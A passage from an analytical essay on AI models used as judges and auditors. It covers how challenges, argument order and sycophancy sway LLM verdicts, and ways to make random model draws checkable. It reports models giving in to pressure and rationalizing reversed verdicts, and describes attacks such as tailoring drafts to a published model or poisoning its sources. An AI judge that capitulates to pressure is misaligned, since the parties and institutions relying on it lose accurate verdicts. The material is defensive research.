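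In this balanced test, 19.4% of verdicts changed. The models ended on the named answer in 49.4% of cases, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request, so naming an answer gave it no advantage. If the neutral request again changed almost nothing, about 9% of verdicts moved towards the named answer and about 11% moved away from it. The models sometimes dropped a verdict even when the challenge supported it, perhaps because any challenge suggested they had made a mistake.

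A party that must challenge before it knows the verdict gains nothing from this weakness, because the challenge is as likely to lose a case as to win one. But a party that sees the verdict first can choose to challenge only when it has lost, so an institution that lets losers reply should not take reassurance from the balanced result.

It does cast doubt on the 49% figure. Only about half of the challenges in the balanced test opposed the verdict, so if 9% of all verdicts moved towards the named answer, about 18% of the opposing challenges succeeded. The 49% rate may depend on the exact wording of the challenge.

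A party does better still if it can choose when to stop. In one balanced run, the researchers challenged each verdict three times in a row. 10% of verdicts differed from the original after the first challenge, 39% after the second, and 19% after the third, but 46% differed after at least one of the three. An institution that allows replies should therefore fix the number of replies in advance and count only the final verdict.

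### Two advocates before one judge

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four AI models of differing skill wrote short arguments for each side, and 20 AI judge set-ups (various models, many with different amounts of reasoning) decided who should win.

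The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should win about half of its contests before a judge that ignores the quality of advocacy. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n contests against each other, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

This is 0 when they win equally often and 0.5 when one of them always wins.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairings, it won between 63% and 90%. The formula treats whichever advocate won more often as the stronger one, so with about 100 contests per pair, chance alone would produce an average of about 54%, which makes the lower averages less striking.

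Part of a strong advocate's advantage came from what it argued. Suttle and Lillis had two versions of the same model compete, one of which had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates between 51% and 68%. But the AI judges also responded to something that human readers did not. They ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who compared the arguments ranked it last. The graduates are a weak standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons.

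Some of the judges' preferences ran in opposite directions. Advocates who made more separate points than their opponents won up to 59% of the time when Alibaba's Qwen3 models judged, but only 43% of the time when one version of Gemini 3 Pro did. A party that doesn't know which model will decide therefore has less reason to pad its claim with extra points.

Reversing the order in which the judge read the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. Suttle and Lillis conclude that this exceeds noise in almost every model, but that is uncertain for the models whose verdicts changed least. Without any arguments to read, GPT-5.1 on a low reasoning setting gave its usual answer 89% of the time. Two runs at that rate can disagree up to 20% of the time, so noise alone could explain why reversing the order changed the winner in 14% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of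 the time, so noise would explain changes in at most 6% of trials, but the winner changed in 18%.

### Erratic and steerable at once

A judge can get a low persuadability score because it forms its own view of the case, or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide on the facts alone, then showed it only an argument for the side it had ruled against. They ran the test both with and without the judge's earlier verdict visible to it. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed for five of the judges.

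| Judge | Order of the two sides reversed | One-sided argument, earlier verdict hidden | One-sided argument, earlier verdict shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 82% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 14% | 19% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11% | 7% | 10% |

GPT-5-nano reacted strongly to the order of the arguments and was persuaded by almost any argument presented alone, even though it had seemed one of the least persuadable judges when there were two advocates. An honest party who asks such a judge once gets a verdict that is close to random, but a party that can control what the judge reads can still improve its odds of a favorable one.

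### What defences achieve

One possible defence is to have the judge commit to an answer before it reads the parties' arguments. The last two columns of the table suggest that this helps some models and harms others. Seeing its earlier verdict made GPT-5.1 harder to persuade, but it made Claude Sonnet 4.5 five times as likely to change its answer. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also changed its answer more often. Suttle and Lillis connect this with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. When an argument arrives as a reply to the verdict, the model may take it for the user's own opinion.

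An operator could avoid this by storing the first verdict and giving the parties' arguments to a fresh copy of the judge that cannot see that verdict. If the two verdicts differed, a human reviewer could look for the argument that caused the difference. Suttle and Lillis did not test this as a defence, but they point out that a judge who decides before hearing from a party cannot give that party a fair hearing, so the first verdict should be provisional.

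Another defence is to hear both sides together. According to Suttle and Lillis, this largely removes the effect of sycophancy, because the judge no longer has a single user to agree with. Ending the conversation at the verdict is the simplest protection against pressure afterwards. The AAA's AI Arbitrator comes close to this, because the parties never see the draft award.

An institution can also identify fragile cases before anyone applies pressure. *Jagged Judges* found that the best predictor of a changed verdict was how evenly its nine models had split at first, which worked better than repeating the question to a single model. Dutta and Moharir found that challenges reversed 75% of verdicts when their two models had initially disagreed and 43% when they had agreed. Sending split cases to a human would therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

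### Correction or capitulation

"It is important that a judge should be open to persuasion," Suttle said in Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, because otherwise the parties would have no reason to argue their case. But Suttle worries that a very persuadable judge favours whoever can afford the best advocate. The cases in the Irish study had no agreed right answer, so it cannot show whether persuasion made the verdicts better or worse. It also did not measure how far the same arguments would sway human judges.

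Where there is a right answer, researchers can count how many of a judge's changes of verdict are for the worse. In *Jagged Judges*, 56–63% were for the worse under the first five levels of pressure, and 70% under the AI persuader. In Dutta and Moharir's first test, which used human preferences as the standard, the figure was 64%. These shares depend heavily on how often the judge was right at first. Dutta and Moharir's models were right 68% of the time, so random changes of verdict would have been for the worse 68% of the time.

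It is more informative to compare how often right and wrong verdicts change. Dutta and Moharir's models gave up 54% of their wrong verdicts and 45% of their right ones, so they showed a slight tendency to correct themselves. Let a be the share of first verdicts that are right, w the share of wrong verdicts that change and r the share of right verdicts that change. When only two verdicts are possible, challenges improve accuracy only if

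(1 − a)w > ar.

At an accuracy of 68%, wrong verdicts would have to change more than twice as often as right ones to keep accuracy from falling. Here they changed only 1.2 times as often, so accuracy would fall to about 55%.

Suppose the judge in the first section, which upheld 80% of deserving claims and 20% of undeserving ones, gave way at the same rates. If every losing claimant could challenge the verdict, and only losing claimants could, the judge would eventually uphold 91% of deserving claims and 56% of undeserving ones. With equal numbers of deserving and undeserving claims, an outsider's confidence that a successful claim deserved to win would drop from 80% to 62%.

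A judge's wrong verdicts may change more often than its right ones even if it doesn't recognize its mistakes, because judges make more mistakes in close cases, where verdicts change more easily under any pressure. To tell whether a judge is correcting a mistake or just giving in, a study would have to vary the reason given in a challenge while keeping its tone the same.

Researchers could take cases with known answers, record the judge's first verdicts, and then send equally insistent replies that give a sound reason, an irrelevant reason or no reason. As in Dutta and Moharir's balanced test, they should choose each reply's side without looking at the verdict, and use a neutral request to reconsider as a baseline. In the renovation dispute, a sound reason would be the email in which the customer approved the extra work, and an irrelevant one would be a claim that three other arbitrators disagree.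 A judge that corrects itself will change its verdict for the email but not for the claim, while one that capitulates will change it about equally often for either.

The judge's explanations are harder to interpret. After a reversal, Dutta and Moharir's models usually gave a new explanation that had little in common with the old one. The researchers see this as a sign of rationalization, but a judge that had found a real mistake would also need a new explanation. They suggest requiring the judge to name a substantive error before changing its verdict. A reviewer could then check whether the first verdict contained that error.

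## What people lose when they cannot foresee the verdict

An unpredictable judge also affects honest parties. They can object that they cannot plan around its verdicts, that it may treat like cases differently, that a verdict decided by chance has no reason behind it, and that bias can be passed off as chance. Each objection has a good reply, but the replies work much better for some kinds of unpredictability than for others.

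### Planning without a known rule

Suppose a customer would pay $5,000 for an extra window that costs a contractor $4,000 to install. The contractor expects a dispute over the bill and thinks the arbiter rejects 30% of such claims, for reasons nobody can foresee. The job would then bring in $3,500 on average, so the contractor turns it down and both sides lose out. If the contractor knew that the arbiter always upheld claims for work the customer had approved in writing, he could get the customer's approval by email and take the job.

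The best reply is that an institution can publish its rules and leave uncertain which model will decide a case. If every model in the pool upholds claims backed by written approval, a contractor who gets approval by email is safe whichever model the institution draws. The uncertainty falls on people who rely on a vague conversation on site. The institution can test this by running the whole pool on sample cases, and it can publish the cases on which all the models agree.

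Planning is also easier when people know the odds. Lawsky (2013), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Tax Law*, imagines a tax authority that audits a taxpayer if it rolls a pair of sixes. The taxpayer cannot foresee the roll but knows the chance of an audit is 1 in 36. If the taxpayer doesn't know how the authority picks its targets, the chance of an audit is unknown too.

Lederman and Sichelman (2013), in *Enforcement as Substance in Tax Compliance*, argue that most of the harm from uncertain taxation comes from odds that nobody can calculate. They cite a 1980s estimate that uncertain taxation cost the United States $15 billion in 1986 dollars. They propose that the tax authority audit different kinds of sellers at different rates and publish the rates. A company that knows its audit rate can plan for it like any other cost. They do not want the authority to catch everybody, because they think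 some evasion can offset the damage done by badly designed taxes.

### When the law itself is unclear

Some tax scholars have suggested that a government could deliberately leave its tax law unclear so that cautious people would report more income. The legal scholar Leigh Osofsky opposes this and argues that deliberate ambiguity may lower revenue, in an article whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Osofsky* (2011).

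Lederman and Sichelman summarize Osofsky's reasons for thinking that unclear tax law can reduce compliance. Most tax penalties do not apply to people who had a reasonable basis for what they reported, and unclear law gives more people such a basis. Unclear law also weakens the tax authority's position in negotiations and gives professional tax preparers more to exploit. Taxpayers who would almost certainly lose under a clear rule may welcome the chance to gamble, and people who find the system unfair may feel less obliged to pay.

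An auditor that hides its criteria may have to check more often, because hidden criteria give violators an excuse that can reduce their penalties. In the inspection game, a supplier who saves 20 by skipping a test and risks a fine of 80 complies if the inspector checks more than 20% of batches. If the fine drops to 20 because the supplier can plead that nobody could have known about the test, the inspector has to check more than 50%.

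Lederman and Sichelman reply that most of these arguments concern unclear law rather than uncertain enforcement. A taxpayer who breaks a clear rule has no excuse, even if an audit is unlikely. They accept that unknown audit odds may attract people who like to gamble, which is one more reason to publish the odds.

*When the IRS Prefers Not to*, an article on the taxation of financial derivatives, acknowledges that clear rules almost always invite new ways of planning around them. It still argues that they are better than a system that leaves honest planners uncertain and often fails to punish serious abuse.

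### Fixing the judge before anyone bets

The strongest case for a predictable AI judge comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and someone has to decide whether it did. Traders had bet more than $6 million on Venezuela's presidential election when the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The traders then disagreed over whether official information or credible reporting should determine the payout.

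Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who works with the research lab of the venture capital firm a16z, proposes a remedy in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. The creator of each contract would name the exact version of an LLM, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult, and record these choices on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can quietly alter. Traders could inspect the choices before betting and stay away if they disliked them. When the contract fell due, the recorded model would run with the recorded prompt, and its answer would decide who gets paid.

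| Manipulation | Effect of fixing the model and prompt |
|---|---|
| Changing the rules after people have bet | Stops it |
| Bribing the people who resolve the contract | Stops it, unless people can overrule the model |
| Letting traders vote on contracts they have bet on | Stops it |
| Editing a source or planting a false story | Leaves it open, though using several independent sources makes it harder |
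| Corrupting the model's training data | Leaves it open, but the attacker must act far in advance |
| Testing false stories on the model first | Makes it easier, because everybody knows which model and prompt to test |

Hall discusses all of these except the last. One example of the risk from sources is a dispute over territory in Ukraine, in which somebody allegedly edited the online map that the contract relied on.

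Hall expects models to make mistakes but argues that traders can allow for them if they know which model will decide: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." Random mistakes hurt the market more directly, by distorting its prices. If an event has a 90% chance of happening and the judge gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, a contract that pays $1 is worth about 82 cents, and an outsider who reads that price as a probability will underestimate the event's chances.

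When a model's mistakes are predictable, the bet is fair, but the price can still be inaccurate. If traders know that the model always accepts official announcements, the price of a contract on a disputed election reflects what the government is likely to announce rather than who is likely to win. Hall criticizes current markets for much the same fault, because their prices mix the chance of an event with guesses about how someone will rule on it.

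Even with a fixed prompt, verdict noise can change the answer, so the contract would also have to specify how the software makes its random choices. If the contract runs for a year, the model's owner would also have to keep that version available throughout.

Hall's argument works best when the people with money at stake do not write what the judge reads. Most traders cannot change an election or the news coverage of it, so they can do little harm if they know the judge in advance. But a contractor who brings a claim writes much of the file, and could use a published model and prompt as a free simulator to see how the judge would rule on different drafts.

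A market could combine both ideas by recording a pool of five models in advance and drawing one at random after the sources close. A false story that fooled only one of the five would be worth a fifth as much to a trader, though a story that fooled all five would keep its full value. Honest traders would still know the procedure and could estimate how the pool would rule on average.

### Like cases with different verdicts

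Two customers with identical complaints may get different verdicts if a random draw sends them to different judges. If half the models in a pool would uphold the complaint, their verdicts will differ half the time. Human courts can be just as uneven. *Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009) cites a study of immigration judges in New York City in which the most generous judge granted asylum in 90% of cases and the strictest in 5%.

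Equal chances are a good substitute for equal treatment only when the claims are about equally strong and there isn't enough for everyone. Two valid complaints about unauthorized withdrawals can both succeed, so an equal chance of success is not a good substitute for upholding both. Lederman and Sichelman discuss equal chances as a defence of random audits, which treat similar taxpayers equally before the draw and unequally afterwards, but this defence will not console a refugee who drew a strict judge.

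Using one fixed model would not guarantee equal treatment either. LLM judges can change their verdicts when the wording changes, so two customers with the same complaint may get different results because one of them described it better. Under a random draw, the difference comes from luck, which favours neither customer in advance, whereas a fixed model that people can test tends to favour whoever can try more drafts. And if the fixed model is wrong about this kind of complaint, both customers get the same wrong verdict.

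An institution can also reduce the inequality directly. Many courts send related cases to the same judge, and an arbitral body could likewise draw one model for a whole group of identical complaints. All the customers would then get the same answer, but if a company faced 1,000 of them, the outcome of every complaint would depend on a single draw. For a question that comes up that often, it would be safer for the full panel to decide once and for later cases to follow its answer.

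### The judge who tossed a coin

A real case illustrates the objection about reasons. Helen Brown, a family court judge in Michigan, had to decide whether two children would spend Christmas Eve with their father or their grandparents. She found the two sides' arguments equally compelling, so she had the question settled by a coin toss, which the father won. Michigan's highest court censured her, though she also faced a second, unrelated charge.

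Samaha thinks the coin was a rational choice. A judge who cannot separate two arguments must break the tie somehow, and the alternatives include pretending to be certain and following private prejudice. A judge who draws lots openly, after a proper effort to decide on the merits, is at least honest with the parties. Yet disciplinary bodies punish judges for drawing lots about once a decade, partly because they believe it makes the public lose respect for the courts. In the one clear exception Samaha finds, some state courts divide jointly owned land into plots of similar value and allocate them by lot.

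The same courts routinely assign cases to judges at random. When judges differ, this makes some outcomes random too, as the asylum figures show. Samaha calls this the case assignment puzzle. He finds the distinction between choosing a judge at random and choosing a winner at random weak, because the litigant's result may depend on chance either way.

Samaha therefore defends the two practices separately. He gives three main reasons for banning coin tosses. Careless judges might use them to clear their workload, a ban may push judges to work harder on difficult cases, and cases that deserve a coin toss are probably rare. He also offers three benefits of assigning judges by lot:

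1. Good judges are scarce, and a lottery gives every litigant the same chance of getting one.
2. A lottery respects the mix of judges that the political appointments process has produced.
3. Random assignment creates a natural experiment, because judges who receive similar cases should reach similar results unless the judges themselves differ.

These benefits carry over poorly to an AI judge drawn from a pool. A good human judge can hear only so many cases, but an institution that knows which model is best can run it on all of them, so it has no need to ration that model by giving some parties a worse one. No elected official chose the models, so using a random draw isn't a way to respect a political choice unless the parties or a public body approve the pool. An institution that wants to compare models can learn more by running them all on the same cases than by assigning them by lottery.

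Two lesser points in Samaha's article apply better to AI judges. A random draw prevents parties from shopping for a judge, which Samaha treats mainly as a convenience for the courts. For AI judges, preventing this is the main reason to use a draw, along with making it harder to tailor a submission to one model. A draw also avoids having to choose the best judge when nobody can agree. But a vote of the full panel avoids that too, so an institution should prefer a draw only when the protection against gaming is worth more than the accuracy lost by not using the full panel.

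The reasons for banning coin tosses also apply differently to AI judges. Software does not get lazy, and an institution could allow a random tiebreak only after a fixed amount of analysis and an almost even vote. But LLM judges make invented certainty a worse problem, because a model can write fluent reasons for either side of a balanced case. An honest institution would report the vote and disclose that it drew the model at random, instead of presenting the winning side's arguments as conclusive.

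### Favouritism behind a claim of chance

People who lose to a judge they could not predict cannot easily tell bad luck from bias. Officials sometimes claim more randomness than there is. Samaha mentions doubts about whether a New York bankruptcy court really assigned some major cases at random in the 1980s. After the United States drew birthdays for the military draft in 1969, men with low draft numbers complained that officials had not mixed the dates properly, so men born late in the year were more likely to get low numbers. A federal judge took the complaint seriously.

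Assigning cases to models at random can expose bias, though. Suppose an institution randomly assigns 400 similar cases to each of two models, and one upholds 50% of claims and the other 40%. If both models were equally likely to uphold a claim, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. This test would not work if parties could choose the model, because the two models would attract different kinds of cases. The institution has to publish which model decided each case and the result. Even then, the comparison cannot reveal a bias that both models share, so the institution should also rerun old cases with the parties' identities changed.

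Random draws can also replace a process that people have learned to exploit. In Louisiana, prosecutors could effectively choose their judges by manipulating the court's calendar, and the state's supreme court recommended assigning judges at random instead. The federal court in Manhattan draws judges in public, and parties may ask to attend. Draws made by software are harder to watch, so outsiders need some other way to check them.

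Outsiders can run the comparison only if the institution publishes its criteria, the models in its pool and their results. The reply to this objection therefore supports open draws, but not secrecy about any of these.

### France's ban on profiling judges

France protects the unpredictability of its human judges by law. Since March 2019, it has been a crime to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their work. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling could lead people to pressure judges or choose courts tactically.

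In the United States, companies sell such profiles. New Atlas' *The art of "judge shopping" is now a precise science* describes Pre/Dicta, which predicts how a named judge will rule in a civil case. It uses the judge's past decisions, net worth, political affiliation and education, and ignores the law and facts of the case. The company claims 86% accuracy. Random assignment stops a party from using the forecast to pick a judge within a court, but a party that learns the judge's name early can still tailor its later arguments to that judge. An arbitral body could also prevent this by drawing its AI judge after both sides have filed.

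The French ban makes judges harder to predict without making their decisions more random. Lawyers who appear before the same judge every month still learn that judge's habits, so the ban mostly hurts outsiders. It also hinders the comparison that would reveal an unfair judge, which is one of the main benefits Samaha sees in assigning cases at random. The Council's concern about pressure is a better argument for the ban, because a published ranking might lead a judge to rule with the statistics in mind.

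That argument doesn't apply to an AI model, which has no career to protect. The ban covers people's names, so it doesn't stop anyone from studying a model's verdicts. If France used an AI judge, parties could lawfully compile a much more detailed profile of it than of a human judge.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It does the same for systems used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, which the Act's introductory text limits to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. A system like the AI Arbitrator would probably count as high-risk if a European institution used it. The introductory text also says that humans must make the final decision.

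These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, amended the Act. It moved the starting date for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026.

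Once the rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs, allow effective human oversight and achieve an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy. These duties do not forbid an institution from drawing a model at random from a pool, but it could not excuse an inaccurate model by pointing to better ones in the pool. The consistency requirement concerns how well the system performs and does not require identical answers every time.

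The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system significantly affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The EU's data protection law adds a right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to have a human step in. In a 2025 case about automated credit checks, the EU's Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used. It suggested that one way to give this is to explain how different data would have changed the result.

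Such explanations can help people game the next verdict if they reveal that a more confident tone would have won, rather than only that written approval was missing. The institution can limit this by explaining the verdict only after it is final and drawing a new model for the next case. None of these rights entitles anyone to a forecast, so the law leaves room for an unpredictable judge that explains its verdicts afterwards.

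### An appeal is also another try

A right of appeal conflicts with any ban on retries. If an institution reruns the same model with the same random choices, it gets the same verdict and corrects nothing. If it makes new random choices, the loser gets another chance to win by luck. Human courts have the same problem. Samaha describes lawyers who filed several copies of a lawsuit and dropped those that went to unsympathetic judges.

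The judge in the earlier example upholds 90% of deserving claims and 10% of undeserving ones, and hears equal numbers of each. The table shows what happens if every losing claimant uses one more chance. The better judge in the third row upholds 98% of deserving claims and 2% of undeserving ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's. The last row assumes that 60% of deserving claimants who lost and 5% of undeserving ones can produce new evidence, and that the judge's error rates stay the same.

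| After losing, a claimant can | Deserving claims that win | Undeserving claims that win | Confidence that a winner deserved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Have the same judge try again | 99% | 19% | 84% |
| Appeal to a better judge | 99.8% | 11.8% | 89% |
| Try again only with new evidence | 95.4% | 10.5% | 90% |

Having the same judge rehear cases rescues most of the people who wrongly lost, but almost doubles the number who wrongly win. Using a better judge rescues more of the people who wrongly lost and adds far fewer wrongful wins. Requiring new evidence rescues fewer people but barely reduces credibility, because someone with a valid claim is much more likely to find a missing email that supports it.

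The damage from reruns depends on who can ask for one. If both sides of a dispute can appeal, and the loser always does, the second verdict always counts and an undeserving claim still wins 10% of the time. Reruns give one side an advantage when only that side can afford to appeal. They also favor companies in audits, because a company will appeal a fail but nobody appeals a pass.

The second judge has to make different mistakes from the first, and models from different companies often make the same ones. An institution could choose an appeal model by testing how much its errors overlap with the first model's, or it could use a human. It should also avoid naming the appeal judge in advance. In the United States, appeals often end with a supreme court or agency head, who is not chosen by lot. If an AI system had a fixed model in that position, a party that already planned to appeal could tailor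 its first submission to that model.

If parties can get a second verdict by presenting new evidence, they will hold some back the first time. To prevent this, the institution can accept only evidence that the party could not reasonably have filed earlier. That rule does not help a contractor whose judge misread an email that was already in the file. Courts may not help either, since US courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, such as corruption or an arbitrator who exceeded the agreed powers. The institution therefore needs a second ground of appeal, for misread evidence. A different judge would first decide only whether the email was misread, and the case would get a new verdict only if it was.

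## Drawing at random in a way that can be checked afterwards

An institution may announce that it picked a model or a firm at random, but nobody can tell from the result alone whether it did. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100. A dishonest official can report tails, and nobody can prove that the coin didn't land that way. Software makes cheating easier, because an operator can run a program thousands of times in minutes and keep the result they like, while a machine that tumbles numbered balls produces only a few results an hour.

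### What an operator could get away with

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) analyses this problem for auctioneers. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are $100 and $60, an auctioneer who takes bids privately can charge the winner $99 and claim that somebody else bid that much. The winner can't object, because an honest auction might have ended the same way.

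Akbarpour and Li call a departure from the rules safe if everything each participant observes could also have happened had the operator followed the rules. A mechanism is credible if its operator cannot gain from any safe departure. A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays their own bid, so the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing other bids.

The definition covers anyone who runs a procedure for other people, including an AI auditor. Suppose the auditor promises to check 200 of 1,000 firms at random, and each firm learns only whether the auditor checked it. A fair draw could include or leave out any firm, so the auditor can safely pick whichever 200 it likes. If it would rather spare a firm that buys other services from it, the scheme isn't credible. A firm has about an 11% chance of being left out of ten fair draws in a row. Even a far less likely streak wouldn't count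 as cheating under the definition, because fair draws could still have produced it.

Akbarpour and Li show that an operator cannot make a mechanism credible by adding its own random choices, because these only give the operator more innocent explanations for its actions. If the auditor had publicly promised to check firms 1 to 200, it could not skip firm 150 without that firm noticing. But the other 800 firms would know they would not be checked. The auditor therefore needs a draw that firms cannot predict while they act and that leaves the auditor no choice afterwards.

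### A protocol in six steps

A public draw at the right moment meets both conditions. The table lists the steps and whom each one restrains.

| Step | Whom it restrains | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The institution publishes its rules, criteria and numbered list of models, with a hash of the whole package | The institution | Changing the rules to suit a case |
| 2. Submissions close, and the institution publishes a hash of each one | The parties and the institution | Tailoring a submission to the draw, or swapping documents |
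| 3. A public source that no party controls produces a seed at a time fixed in step 1 | Everyone | Choosing or foreseeing the draw |
| 4. A published formula turns the seed into criteria, a model and the random choices for sampling | The institution | Interpreting the seed to suit itself |
| 5. The institution runs the judge once and issues the verdict | The institution | Rerunning the judge until it likes the answer |
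| 6. Anyone entitled to see the record reruns the judgment | The institution and its suppliers | Reporting a verdict that the model did not give |

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, called a hash. Changing one comma in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. An institution that publishes a file's hash therefore commits itself to that file. It can commit to many gigabytes of model weights this way without releasing them, and show them to a court later. When the item is easy to guess, such as a number from 1 to 5, the institution should add a long random string before hashing it. Otherwise anyone could hash all five possibilities and see which one matches.

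Step 1 fixes the models and the prompt in advance, as Hall's proposal for prediction markets does, but nobody knows which model will decide until the parties have filed. The protocol doesn't stop a party from testing drafts on every model in the pool before filing.

An arbiter would draw only the model and the sampling, while an auditor can draw the criteria too.

### A panel of five models

Suppose an auditor has a panel of five models and a standard with ten requirements, and will use one model to check three requirements. The auditor can adapt a method from *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, uses this method to pick ten committee members from about 100 volunteers.

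The auditor first names its sources of chance. In Eastlake's made-up example, these are two state lotteries and a day's horse races. They produce the numbers 9319, then 2, 5, 8, 10 and 12, then 9, 18, 26, 34, 41 and 45. The auditor joins them into one line of text, adds a counter that goes up by one each time, and hashes each version. Every hash is a very large number that anyone can recompute. Using the values that Eastlake prints, the draw goes as follows:

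1. The first value divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 1. Adding one gives position 2, so model 2 will judge.
2. The second value divided by 10 leaves 8, so the auditor checks requirement 9.
3. The third value divided by 9 leaves 4. The fifth of the nine remaining requirements is requirement 5.
4. The fourth value divided by 8 leaves 7. The eighth of the eight that still remain is requirement 10.
5. The fifth value becomes the seed for the model's sampling.

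The auditor had no choice to make once the lottery results were out. If it audits several firms using the same results, it should add each firm's registration number to the results before hashing, so that each firm gets its own draw. It should not use numbers that it assigns after seeing the results, because it could then match firms to convenient draws.

Eastlake's example uses an older hash function called MD5. Researchers can now construct different files with the same MD5 hash, so a new system should use a stronger function.

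### Lotteries, dice and beacons

Public authorities already use draws like this. In 2003, Brazil's federal anti-corruption agency began using public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit, usually 50 or 60 at a time, and invited journalists and political parties to watch. This made it hard for the government to send auditors only to its opponents' towns. The auditors examined federal money that the towns had already spent, so mayors could not change the conduct being audited after the draw.

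In Colorado, election officials roll ten-sided dice in public to produce a 20-digit seed that determines which ballots officials will check by hand. Before the roll, counties must submit a list of their ballots and a record of how the machines read each one. Otherwise, a dishonest official could wait for the roll and then falsify only the records of ballots that weren't selected.

Eastlake recommends three or four sources, because each extra one might be late or ambiguous. The strongest should come last, because someone with a little influence over a weak final source could use the earlier results to work out which number would produce the selection they wanted. He advises against share prices, which companies and exchanges can make ambiguous through mergers or trading halts. In 2011, the IETF used a Canadian lottery and the US national debt (Krishnan, 2011, *Nomcom 2011-2012*).

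Software can get its seeds faster from a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs one, but some people distrust it because the institute once standardized a random number generator in which the National Security Agency had very likely hidden a backdoor. Kroll and colleagues, who describe this concern, suggest mixing several sources. The mixture is unpredictable if at least one source is run honestly and nobody can choose their contribution after seeing the others.

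An official lottery can also be rigged. A worker at the association that ran the American lottery Hot Lotto installed software on the computer that made the draws and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

### Keeping an inspection secret until it happens

A public seed works badly for surprise inspections, because a firm can read the beacon and calculate when the auditor is coming. One solution is to combine a public number with a secret one. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes computer scientist Ed Felten's example of choosing which airline passengers to search. The security agency picks a secret random number each morning and publishes a commitment to it. After the checkpoint closes, the agency reveals the number, and the public can verify that the agency followed the rule. Officials can also roll dice in public after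 the commitment and add the result, so that the agency can't pick a number that targets somebody it expects that day.

A verifiable random function does the same job without a new commitment every day. The auditor keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key in advance. Each morning, it feeds the beacon's latest value and a firm's registration number into the function, which returns a random-looking number and a proof. Nobody can compute the number without the secret key, but anyone can check it with the public key and the proof. Only one number per input will pass this check.

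If the auditor's rule is to visit whenever the number falls in the lowest 5% of the range, the firm faces a 5% chance of a visit each day and cannot predict when one will come. The inspector can show the proof on arrival, and the auditor can later publish the proofs for the other days to show that it did not skip any visits. An employee with access to the key could still warn the firm.

### Why a language model makes a poor die

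An institution that skips these steps and just tells its LLM judge to pick at random may get predictable picks. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked a model for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. Its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. When the researchers told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families also favoured particular numbers.

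*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models choosing a number from 1 to 5 picked 3 most often in 30 of 33 combinations of model and test condition. An operator who knew this could list its favourite model third in a panel of five and let the judge "draw" it. The study also compared 15 models before and after they were trained to follow instructions, and all 15 chose less evenly afterwards.

Models do better on some tasks. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the models it tested produced four-digit PINs almost evenly, although several were close to even in one language and badly skewed in another. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), strong models can generate fairly good random numbers with a software tool or by working through a random number algorithm step by step.

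A perfectly even choice would still not be enough, because outsiders could not tell whether the operator had asked more than once. A party might also influence the choice through the wording of its submission. Yang (2025) points out in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* that choosing to randomize is a separate skill from producing random numbers. In his small test on older models, the stronger ones tended to use random moves supplied by the system when told that this was the best strategy. An AI auditor can therefore help decide what should be random, but it should get the random numbers from elsewhere.

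### Late files, second draws and missing models

The protocol is most vulnerable when an error forces someone to decide what to do. In 2006, the IETF published its list of volunteers late, and it included an ineligible person. The chair proposed a new draw. *ietf nomcon fiasco* (2006) describes the dilemma that whoever compiled the late list could have biased the selection, but a new draw would set a precedent for redrawing until the result was acceptable.

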